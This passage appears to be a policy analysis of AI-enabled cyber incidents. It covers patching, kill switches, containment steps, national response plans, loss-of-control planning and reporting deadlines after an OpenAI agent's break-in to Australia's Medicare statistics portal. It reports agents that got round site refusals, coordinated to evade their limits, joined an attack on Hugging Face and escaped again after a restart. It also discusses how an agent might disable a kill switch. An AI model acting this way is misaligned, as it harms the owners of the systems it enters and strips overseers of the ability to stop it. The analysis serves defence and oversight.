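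Withdrawing a service causes harms that the calculation leaves out. If the city took down its online form for parking permits, residents would have to queue at a counter, and some couldn't get there. Governments are less free to withdraw a service than businesses are to drop an unprofitable product. But an attack can also take services offline. Some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

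The easiest systems to start with are those the public wouldn't miss. A national strategy could require every department to name an owner for each of its internet-facing systems and switch off any that nobody claims. Departments can put tools that only staff use behind a private login. The remaining choices are harder, and ministers should make them openly, because a service with few users may still be essential to those users.

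Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days in systems that have to stay exposed. MODA, Taiwan's digital ministry, expected patching work to double in the second half of 2026 and recommends average repair time as the main measure of performance. It also wants contracts to set deadlines for suppliers, which is sensible because a department often can't repair software that someone else maintains.

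A hurried patch can break the service it protects. The NCSC suggests turning on suppliers' automatic updates where they don't interrupt the service. It also accepts that finding and patching each flaw by hand can't keep pace with AI, and that technology needs to prevent whole classes of flaw from the start. Repair time is also an incomplete measure, because if the frameworks mostly exploit leaked passwords and bad settings, as the NCSC found in November, a department could patch everything within an hour and still let an agent in.

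Old systems are the hardest to secure because their makers may no longer issue patches. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, complained of "End-of-life systems kept running for just one more year", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The NCSC advises replacing any system that can't be brought back into support, Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports. Haigh would take exposed old systems offline if staff can't patch or monitor them, and would assume that attackers may already be inside.

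Replacing a benefits or tax system can take years, so disconnecting it from the internet is often the only quick option. Replacement also needs funding. If a strategy tells departments to retire old systems without paying for new ones, they will probably keep using the old ones for another year.

### AI for defenders

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by a Washington think tank, argues that defenders will fall behind if they rely on work at human speed. It wants organisations to use advanced models to find weaknesses and help write the patches, then to run AI defences that watch for attacks and make repairs continuously. Its main recommendations for the US government are:

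- Congress should require organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities, or at least give them strong incentives to.
- Congress should fund help for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which would otherwise lag.
- The White House should agree baseline security requirements with AI companies, and apply them to software bought by agencies and their contractors six months later.
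- CISA should design a system for tracking breaches, with a new federally funded research centre to handle the data.

There is some evidence that AI tools can help defenders. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a test version of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. But CSIS accepts that most of the best results so far come from controlled settings and pilots, so a government that bought the tools now would not know how well they work at scale.

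GAO is more cautious. It lists 16 policy options without formally recommending any of them. One is to apply basic security practices better. Others are to require a person to authorise consequential actions by defensive AI, to keep a rule-based or manual fallback in case the AI fails, and to restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified. GAO also found no widely accepted way to evaluate how good generative AI is at defence, which would make certification difficult.

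CSIS's wish for speed conflicts with GAO's option of human authorisation. An agent that has to wait an hour for permission to disconnect a server loses most of its advantage. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warns that defensive agents "might struggle to keep up" because defenders, unlike attackers, have to avoid breaking the systems they protect. The NCSC's answer is to estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest ones first. For instance, an agent might block one suspicious login for ten minutes without asking, but need approval to shut down the payroll system.

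Even good tools may not help small organisations. The open-source project cURL had to stop paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of poor AI-generated reports, according to Just Security. AI had made reports easier to produce, but people still had to read each one. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos described a worker at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), he says the government should fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share, and regional responders who understand industrial equipment. His company sells security, but shared monitoring would help a utility like this more than another advisory.

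### Models that no developer can switch off

Closing an attacker's account works only while the model runs on machines the developer controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see what attackers do with their copies or make them install a safer version. The copies keep any restrictions trained into the model, but CSIS notes that open-weight models either lack such constraints or have ones that users can easily remove.

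Attackers already prefer such models. The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, particularly DeepSeek's cheap Flash family. Some attackers may reach these models through a paid service, which could still cut them off. Others use commercial American models through illegal resellers, and the developers' controls remain useful in those cases.

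Withdrawing a tool achieves little once people have copies, as ARTEX shows. Its creator removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October because of the abuse, but by late November researchers had counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Police work was more effective in at least one case, when South Korean officers arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX.

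Controls on the leading closed models therefore delay attackers, though estimates of the delay vary. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The comparison covered progress up to February 2026, and AISI cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then. In August, Google's red team expected open-weight models to catch up in six to twelve months. Haigh expects them to gain the ability to solve Zero Energy during 2027.

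If he is right, a department that plans to replace its exposed systems by 2029 will be vulnerable for a year or more to attackers whom no developer can stop. It would need to disconnect those systems or put them behind stronger barriers in the meantime.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of break-in rates between organisations with the familiar measures and similar ones without them. Current figures don't allow this comparison. The NCSC's 88% figure covers how successful attackers got in, but doesn't measure how many attempts the same controls stopped. CSIS's breach database could help if each report recorded which controls the victim had, how the intruder entered and how long each stage took.

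If well-protected organisations rarely suffer serious break-ins while less protected ones do, CISA and the specialists in Johnson's article are right about the measures, and governments should spend money on getting more organisations to adopt them. If investigators keep finding new techniques or unknown flaws in attacks on well-protected organisations, the measures are no longer enough. If Roth's worry about time is justified, investigators would find that the alarms worked but the data was gone before anyone acted on them.

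AISI can test part of this without waiting for real attacks. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in Zero Energy and to start models both outside and inside the network. Adding current patches and a staffed security team would make the results even more informative. If a model succeeded under those conditions, that would be strong evidence against relying on ordinary security measures, at least for organisations that can't respond faster than AISI's team.

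Britain could also run an experiment on real businesses. It has a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of certification under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic security controls. The discount is worth about £240 to £375 per business, so the fund could cover roughly 6,400 to 10,000 businesses. If more apply than the fund can pay for, the government could choose by lottery and, a year later, compare break-ins at the businesses that won with those at the businesses that lost.

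## Who stops an agent that is causing harm, and who gives the order?

Few organisations automatically stop an agent that acts outside its assigned role. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. 11% said they blocked such an agent automatically, while 38% waited for a person to approve the action and 24% only logged it, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*.

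Who can stop an agent depends on where it is running. An operator can switch off its own agent, but a business that rents one may need the vendor's help. An organisation that finds a stranger's agent in its systems can only close off those systems. If the agent is running on hijacked machines, nobody may be able to switch it off.

### The steps of a response

Practices 5 to 7 of the October document from NIST, the NSA and CISA cover evidence, shutdown and recovery. Suppose a software company's coding agent starts copying customer records to an outside website at night.

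Staff first confirm that the alarm is real. The National Law Review reports that the agencies want people to verify the key facts and want any AI cross-check to use a different family of models, presumably because related models tend to make the same mistakes. The company can take some steps before the alarm is confirmed, such as blocking the website while someone reads the logs. It can unblock the site if the copying turns out to be a backup.

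Next, staff cut the agent's access and revoke credentials. The agencies advise revoking every credential the agent accessed, which may include more than the company gave it. If the agent opened a file of passwords, staff have to change every password in it. Participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted containment to follow an agent's permissions, according to ExecutiveGov. The company would list the services those permissions open and cut off the agent's access to each one.

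Under Practice 6, the company then automatically shuts down the affected runs and pauses similar agents while staff check whether those agents took part or have the same faulty controls. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, so stopping one would have achieved very little. The article recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that none is still active or can still reach a system. A drill might have revealed the version of OpenAI's model that stayed in use after the July shutdown.

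Staff have to preserve the evidence before anyone cleans up. The agencies' list includes model weights, checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), the agent's environment, network logs and the actions the controls blocked. Investigators can't count on reproducing the incident later, because an AI system may respond differently the second time. Single-use infrastructure deletes each environment when the task ends, so the shutdown command needs to freeze the environment and suspend the deletion.

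A business that rents its agent doesn't hold the model's weights, so it can't save them. Its vendor, reseller or cloud provider may hold the technical records and what is needed to repair the agent. The workshop's participants wanted contracts to cover evidence, audit rights and notice of incidents. A customer has much more leverage over those terms before it signs than during an incident.

To recover under practice 7, staff rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness code and tool settings. They also patch or report the flaws the agent used, and check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

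The agencies suggest replaying the incident against the stronger controls, which is a sensible minimum. Before a restart after a serious incident, testers also need to look for new ways an agent could get out. OpenAI's failed restart on 7 July might well have passed a replay test, because the agents got out by a new route.

### Permission in advance

Several of these steps interrupt people's work, so staff often need permission to take them. Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, advised the NIST workshop that organisations should settle this beforehand with a containment decision tree. For each AI system, the organisation works out what it can isolate without breaking its service, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be.

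Suppose that at 02:00 an intruding agent starts copying the records of a pension office's 600,000 members, at 10,000 a minute. An alarm goes off at 02:05, and the analyst on duty confirms it by 02:10. Disconnecting the database takes two minutes, but it also halts payments and takes down the members' website, so the office's rules require a director's approval. The director has to be woken and then asks for a second opinion, so permission takes an hour.

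| | Analyst must ask | Analyst may act | Software acts on the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 02:05 | 02:05 | 02:05 |
| Analyst confirms | 02:10 | 02:10 | Afterwards |
| Permission | 03:10 | Given in advance | Given in advance |
| Database disconnected | 03:12 | 02:12 | 02:07 |
| Records copied | 600,000 | 120,000 | 70,000 |

If the analyst has to ask the director for permission to stop the agent, the agent sends out the last record at 03:00, ten minutes before the director agrees. Giving the analyst that permission in advance saves 480,000 records and requires no new technology.

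The permission has to be specific enough for staff on duty at night to act without asking first. For example, it might let them disconnect the members' database for up to two hours if two separate logs show bulk copying, provided they call the director straight afterwards. It should also protect staff who make a reasonable mistake, or they will keep asking for approval before they act. For systems such as a hospital's ventilators or a town's water pumps, staff should have to get approval first, and a log entry alone should not be enough to justify disconnecting them.

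The office can estimate the cost of a wrong shutdown. Suppose a needless disconnection costs €20,000 in late payments and staff time, and each stolen record costs €1 to put right. Acting without waiting for the director saves €480,000 if the alarm is real and wastes €20,000 if it isn't. This is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 480,000), or 4%, and an analyst who has checked two logs is far more certain than that.

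### Should software give the order?

Automatic disconnection is harder to justify by the same calculation. Removing the analyst's five minutes saves another 50,000 records, worth €50,000, so it pays only if at least 29% of alarms are real. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, as with the imaginary national detector described earlier, the office would repeatedly shut down over false alarms.

Software can take a smaller step, though. Locking the one account that is doing the copying might cost €100 in lost work, which would be worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 500 were real. The office could automate the lock and leave decisions about the database to the analyst. However, an agent that has collected other passwords may keep copying after the lock. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of the security company Palo Alto Networks similarly recommends automated playbooks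 that reduce privileges or demand another login while an analyst investigates, because quarantining a machine is very disruptive when the alarm is wrong. His company sells a product that does this.

The main argument for going further is speed. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reports. Many organisations also have no analyst on duty at 02:10. In the October practices, NIST and its partners tell developers to write a control policy with set responses to defined scenarios and to build the means of enforcing it automatically. Automatic enforcement suits the practices' main audience because a wrong shutdown during training or testing wastes computing time, whereas one in a deployed system interrupts service to customers.

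The security company Check Point wants the kill switch to be a last resort. Stopping an agent can leave a software migration half finished or a customer's request unanswered, and if a safeguard interrupts people too often, they will find ways round it. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, a Finnish report, describes Check Point's alternative, steering. Software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe way to continue. In Check Point's experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no protection. These were a security company's own research tests, so they don't show how well a product would work.

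Check Point would still stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, but steer one that is only overzealous. Staff often can't tell the two apart at first, so it is safer to base the response on what the agent is about to do, and to stop any agent that is about to email out the whole members' database. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) also treats containment as correcting a model's behaviour, but the pension office didn't have time for that.

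An attacker who learns what triggers an automatic switch could also set it off on purpose and take the service down without breaking in. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, an agent that can escape its limits might be able to disable the switch, which is a reason to keep the switch on a separate machine or in hardware. IT Brew also raises the question of who has the authority to stop an agent built into business software. The vendor may want to halt every copy while one customer's chief information officer needs hers to keep running. The contract could let either side stop the agent but require both to agree before it restarts.

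Jason Rebholz, who heads the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible because people use so many different models and agents. He compares it to shutting down the internet globally, and advises organisations to control their own agents and keep other people's out. That is good advice for most businesses, but it doesn't address who stops an agent that has already got in.

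### When the agent belongs to a stranger

Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's agents out of its systems, but it couldn't switch them off because they were running on OpenAI's machines. An organisation in that position first sees an odd login or a burst of traffic. It may not realise that an agent is responsible, and even if it does, it may not know which company to call.

SANS, a security training organisation, drew nine questions for companies from one incident. One is whether their plans cover a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call and what to request. Another is whether they could cope if their AI provider refused to process the evidence. A model's safeguards may not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker writing it, so a victim that relies on a commercial model could lose access to it during the investigation.

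Under the October practices, developers should open a channel for reports from outsiders. An inbox that nobody reads overnight would arguably meet this requirement, and a victim that can't identify the developer wouldn't know where to send a report. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises preserving AI-related evidence and testing containment and escalation beforehand. These steps help the victim respond but don't stop the agent.

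A national cyber agency could pass victims' reports to the organisations able to stop the agent. The victim would send the agency the addresses, account names and times it had recorded, and the agency would ask round-the-clock contacts at developers, testing firms and cloud providers whether any of their agents matched. Each contact would need the authority to pause a run, as the pension office's analyst does. They would also need a way to check that the request was genuine, since someone could forge a complaint to halt a competitor's work. A mistaken pause would delay a developer's test by a few hours, which is much less harmful than another day of break-ins. This arrangement wouldn't stop agents run by criminals, who would ignore the request.

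### The national plan

The United States has a National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016. CISA issued a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until 14 February 2025. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος still described the update as a draft on 28 November 2026. The 2016 plan stays in effect until the update is published, according to CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*.

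The draft plan divides the work into four strands, according to Nextgov's *CISA issues updated draft of national cyber incident response plan* (2024): helping the victim protect and restore its systems (asset response), investigating and disrupting whoever is responsible (threat response), intelligence support, and the victim's own response. CISA describes the plan as a flexible structure rather than a step-by-step manual, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Unveils New National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. The plan helps agencies coordinate, but an official who wanted to order a company to switch off an agent would need authority from elsewhere.

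Threat response is poorly suited to a stray agent. In CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2025), it involves law enforcement and intelligence agencies working to attribute the incident and hold the perpetrators to account. In a control incident, there is a company to identify but perhaps no crime, and the victim most needs someone to reach that company quickly.

The size of the federal response depends on an incident's severity, rated from level 0 to level 5. The draft plan applies from level 2, which covers incidents that may have wider consequences. A high-level federal response begins at level 3, which covers attacks likely to affect public health or safety, the economy or national security, according to the Associated Press's *Citing cyber 'revolution,' Obama issues attack response plan* (2016). Level 5 is an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, the stability of the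 government or people's lives.

Thresholds keep minor incidents from swamping federal agencies, but they can also exclude serious ones. *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland*, a US Army War College article, examines three cases. Two had a nationwide impact, but coordination suffered badly and neither was classed as "significant", which would have required the government to form a coordination group.

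An agent's break-in could easily look minor in its first hours. Anthropic's malicious software package ran on only 15 real systems, but a package on a public registry can spread much further. Officials could raise the level of any incident in which nobody has been able to stop the agent, even if the known damage is small.

CISA has rehearsed AI incidents, though mostly of a different kind. Its first exercise brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek. Cisco, which took part in one of the exercises, lists OpenAI, Amazon, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among other participants. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the second exercise, which tested a draft playbook for cooperation between government and industry.

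The first exercise dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information on them. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon placed the playbook's very similar definition under the heading "AI Under Attack". A case like the Medicare break-in, where an agent enters an ordinary statistics portal, seems to fall outside that definition. The people who would need to talk to each other in such a case have at least met, but they practised for attacks on AI systems.

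NIST's plans address the problem more directly. Its Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop of more than 400 participants, warns that response procedures built for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST therefore intends to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Stray agents would fall mainly under Part B, which would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but NIST hasn't yet committed to producing it.

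NIST has set no deadlines for this work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the guide, came out more than twelve years after the previous one. NIST also plans exercises, a community for sharing lessons, and a task group on containing agents, which could give developers and responders something to use sooner. The White House's AI Action Plan had also asked for equipment, such as "fly-away kits" that response teams can take to a site. One of these kits might help a small victim without its own specialists more than a revised guide would.

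CISA may struggle to do more. Workforce cuts have affected about a third of its staff, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). Under its October strategy, the agency will give less priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches" and concentrate on removing adversaries from the most important infrastructure. A developer's agent that got out of a test isn't an adversary in the usual sense, and its victim may not be important infrastructure. CISA must begin reviewing its services by 25 December 2026, which gives it an early chance to decide whether it will help such victims.

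Other countries are probably no better prepared. One finding in The Future Society's (2026) report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about serious AI incidents, is headed "Response capacity exists on paper only".

### When nobody has a switch

An agent's harness, its model or both can end up on a machine that the operator doesn't control. If the harness is running on a hijacked server but still sends its requests to the developer's model, the developer can stop the agent by refusing them. This doesn't work if someone, or the agent itself, has also copied the model's weights. A copy of a smaller model could also run on many more machines than a copy of one of the largest.

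Cloud and network companies would then be the ones able to act. A cloud provider can suspend the rented machines, keep copies of their disks for investigators and look for other accounts with the same payment details. A network provider can block traffic to and from a machine, which cuts off the agent but leaves it running. If the agent is on private hardware, police would need a warrant and an address. These companies can't easily judge how dangerous the agent is, so they would need a request from a body that has seen the developer's evidence, and an agreement about who pays if the request was a mistake.

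*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers planning for much worse cases. In the paper, "loss of control" refers only to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The July break-ins don't meet that definition because OpenAI was able to shut its agents down.

The response starts with containment, which means cutting the system off from the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it needs to keep running. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone relaxes the containment. Otherwise the system could start again, perhaps from dormant copies on other devices. Recovery has to repair the damage from both the incident and the containment measures.

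Gruetzemacher matches the measures to the cause and severity of the harm. In accidental cases, such as agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, a circuit-breaker cuts in automatically and people can reset it quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In adversarial cases, where an AI system is deliberately undermining human control, officials authorise increasingly drastic steps.

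| Severity | Accidental | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI deployed against the agent |
| Class 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of the national network, controls on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
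| Class 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects accepted |

Class 0 circuit-breakers are easy to support. They overlap with the October practices, and Gruetzemacher is right that governments and companies could deploy them now with little political difficulty. Class 2 is much harder to justify. The paper accepts that losing power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people, so a wrong shutdown might do more harm than almost any incident to date. In the pension office's calculation, the analyst had to be surer when a mistake would do more harm. By the same reasoning, a Class 2 shutdown would require great certainty, but the paper leaves aside how anyone would detect the threat or verify that it was real.

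The division by cause is also less clear in practice. OpenAI's agents coordinated to get round their limits, but they did so to finish their exercises. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy include takeover by an adversary among the ways operators could lose control of a highly capable hacking agent. In that case, a hostile person is directing the agent, which may only be following instructions, so it fits neither category well. Responders may have to start with quick, reversible measures and work out the cause later.

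Resilience may be the paper's most useful idea for a national strategy. One form makes it physically harder for an AI system to escape human control, for example through hardware that stops an autonomous machine from acting without cryptographic authorisation, or hand-operated shut-offs at power plants. The other prepares a country to live through a shutdown, with more secure supplies of food and medicine and backup sources of power. Officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the country can manage the harm it causes. Backup power is also useful in a storm, so the money isn't wasted if no AI system ever escapes. Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience would also deter hostile AI systems by making them less certain that a takeover would succeed, but that is speculation.

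Plans for the higher classes appear to exist only as analysis. Gruetzemacher calls the framework preliminary, and cites work at the think tank RAND on three global options: specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nobody can rehearse these options in full. Discussion exercises are easy to arrange, and In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play on decisions about a fictional AI system. These exercises test judgement but don't check that emergency phone numbers work. A government could check them by placing a harmless agent on rented machines at several cloud providers, reporting it to the national cyber agency on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes to stop the last copy.

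## Who must be told about an incident, and how soon?

OpenAI first told Australia about the Medicare break-in by emailing a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. It had no clear legal duty to tell anyone. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they could choose whether to notify the victims of their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

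### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

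The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures. When the site refused some requests, the agent found a way around the refusals.

The agent read both public and non-public files. In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, a list of file names, and a small test file it had created on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data or kept a way back in. The portal is separate from the main Medicare system and holds no individual records. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according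 to Information Age.

A government that asks for early reports has to expect corrections, as happened with part of the early official account here. In September, Marles said that the agent's contacts with three other government websites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the time of a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

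### 54, 30 and 5 days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | – |
| 11 August | OpenAI becomes aware of it | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 30 |
| 15 September | Services Australia alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 5 |

In Australian time the first two dates are 19 June and 12 August, which makes the second interval a day shorter.

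The 54-day delay came from a failure to detect the break-in. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted the company to review billions of earlier runs. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email. A reporting deadline can't shorten this kind of delay, because it starts to run only once somebody knows about the incident.

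OpenAI chose to wait the 30 days, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data and a mistaken notice would have wasted the agency's time. But the email was five paragraphs long, and OpenAI could have sent most of it as a provisional warning in August. On 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person and didn't raise the subject, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying the Guardian's findings. Kwon apologised to the inquiry and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to warn people with partial information.

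Services Australia has also been slow to report its own breaches. Auditors looked at 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It reported 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. An existing law covered these breaches of personal information, so a legal duty alone doesn't guarantee prompt reporting.

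In the last five days, the problem was routing the news within government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the minister for government services tabled on 23 November. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff found it nearly 36 hours later, at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a daily check of the mailbox. They began validating it on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, the day the agency alerted the Australian Signals Directorate. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute only on 19 September, nine days after the email.

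The mailbox was for members of the public to report weaknesses. OpenAI's email also described a "security vulnerability", although the company's own model had already used it to get in. Staff normally check whether a reported weakness is real before raising an alarm. A report headed "our agent entered your server on 18 June" might have gone to the incident team on Friday afternoon.

### What the existing rules would have required

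The table lists five sets of rules and the Australian proposal. The last column gives the deadline each would have set for a first report on the Medicare break-in, if it had applied.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Medicare date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |
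| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the same bodies | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; from 2 to 15 days for other harms | 16 August |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 26 August |
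| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | 14 August |
| US critical infrastructure law | The organisation attacked, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after it reasonably believes one has occurred | 14 or 18 September |
| Australian review | AI companies; recipient not settled | Misaligned behaviour, agentic cyber incidents and possibly more | Not settled | None |

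The EU's duties on these developers already apply, and the code of practice is a voluntary way of meeting them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The US law on critical infrastructure dates from 2022, but its reporting duty depends on a final rule, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it.

Of these deadlines, New York's would have brought the earliest warning, 27 days before OpenAI's email. That warning would still have come 57 days after the break-in, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover it.

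Most of these rules would probably not have applied. California lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that read some internal files on a statistics server fits none of these. The EU code's "serious cybersecurity breach" comes closest, but OpenAI could have argued that the incident wasn't serious, or that the Act didn't cover an unreleased model used only inside the company.

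For a case like Medicare, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under a strategy that copied both New York's 72-hour deadline and its definition, OpenAI would still have decided whether to report.

It also matters when the deadline starts, because if it runs from when a developer is certain, a company that is still "validating" can wait for weeks. The EU code avoids this by covering cases where a developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. It also lets the developer report in stages: a first report by the deadline, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages would suit a developer in OpenAI's position, which knew in August that something had happened but not everything about it.

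Of the six, only the US critical infrastructure law puts the duty to report on the victim. Under that law, Services Australia's deadline might have been 14 September, counting from when it read the email on 11 September, or 18 September, counting from when it confirmed the weakness on 15 September. It would have missed the first deadline by a day. A victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so when an agent leaves few traces, this kind of rule depends on a warning from the developer.

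Another gap in the European, Californian and New York rules is that they require reports to public authorities but not to the organisation the agent entered. If OpenAI had reported to California's emergency office by 26 August, Services Australia would have found out only if that office had told it.

US senators are considering a narrower duty, in a bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA.

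### Has Australia decided to require reports?

News reports on 10 November disagreed about whether Australia would require AI companies to report incidents. CNA reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, reported that the government would consider such a requirement.

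The difference comes from two statements made on the same day. In the first, a rapid review led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published 18 recommendations. The third recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18, but this one commits it only to considering the idea, which EconoTimes notes has no start date.

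The second was a press conference at which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further, describing the recommendations as including mandatory reporting by AI companies. He also said that mandatory safety and security protections would be part of AI legislation planned for 2027. So the government has announced that it plans to require reports, but no such duty exists yet and parliament hasn't seen a bill. "Immediately" is also stricter than the review's "time-bound", which could mean a day or a month.

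Some details may come sooner. Albanese said national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out a proper way to notify the government, but the length of the reporting period remained unclear, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government will also clarify when its own agencies must report and escalate incidents, which addresses the five days lost in September.

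Australia already has 72-hour reporting rules, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that an AI rule might mirror them. One covers businesses that pay a ransom to hackers. The other covers operators of critical infrastructure, who have 12 hours if the impact is significant. Both require the victim to report, so copying them without changing who reports would not have shortened OpenAI's 30-day delay.

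### Telling victims, the government and the public

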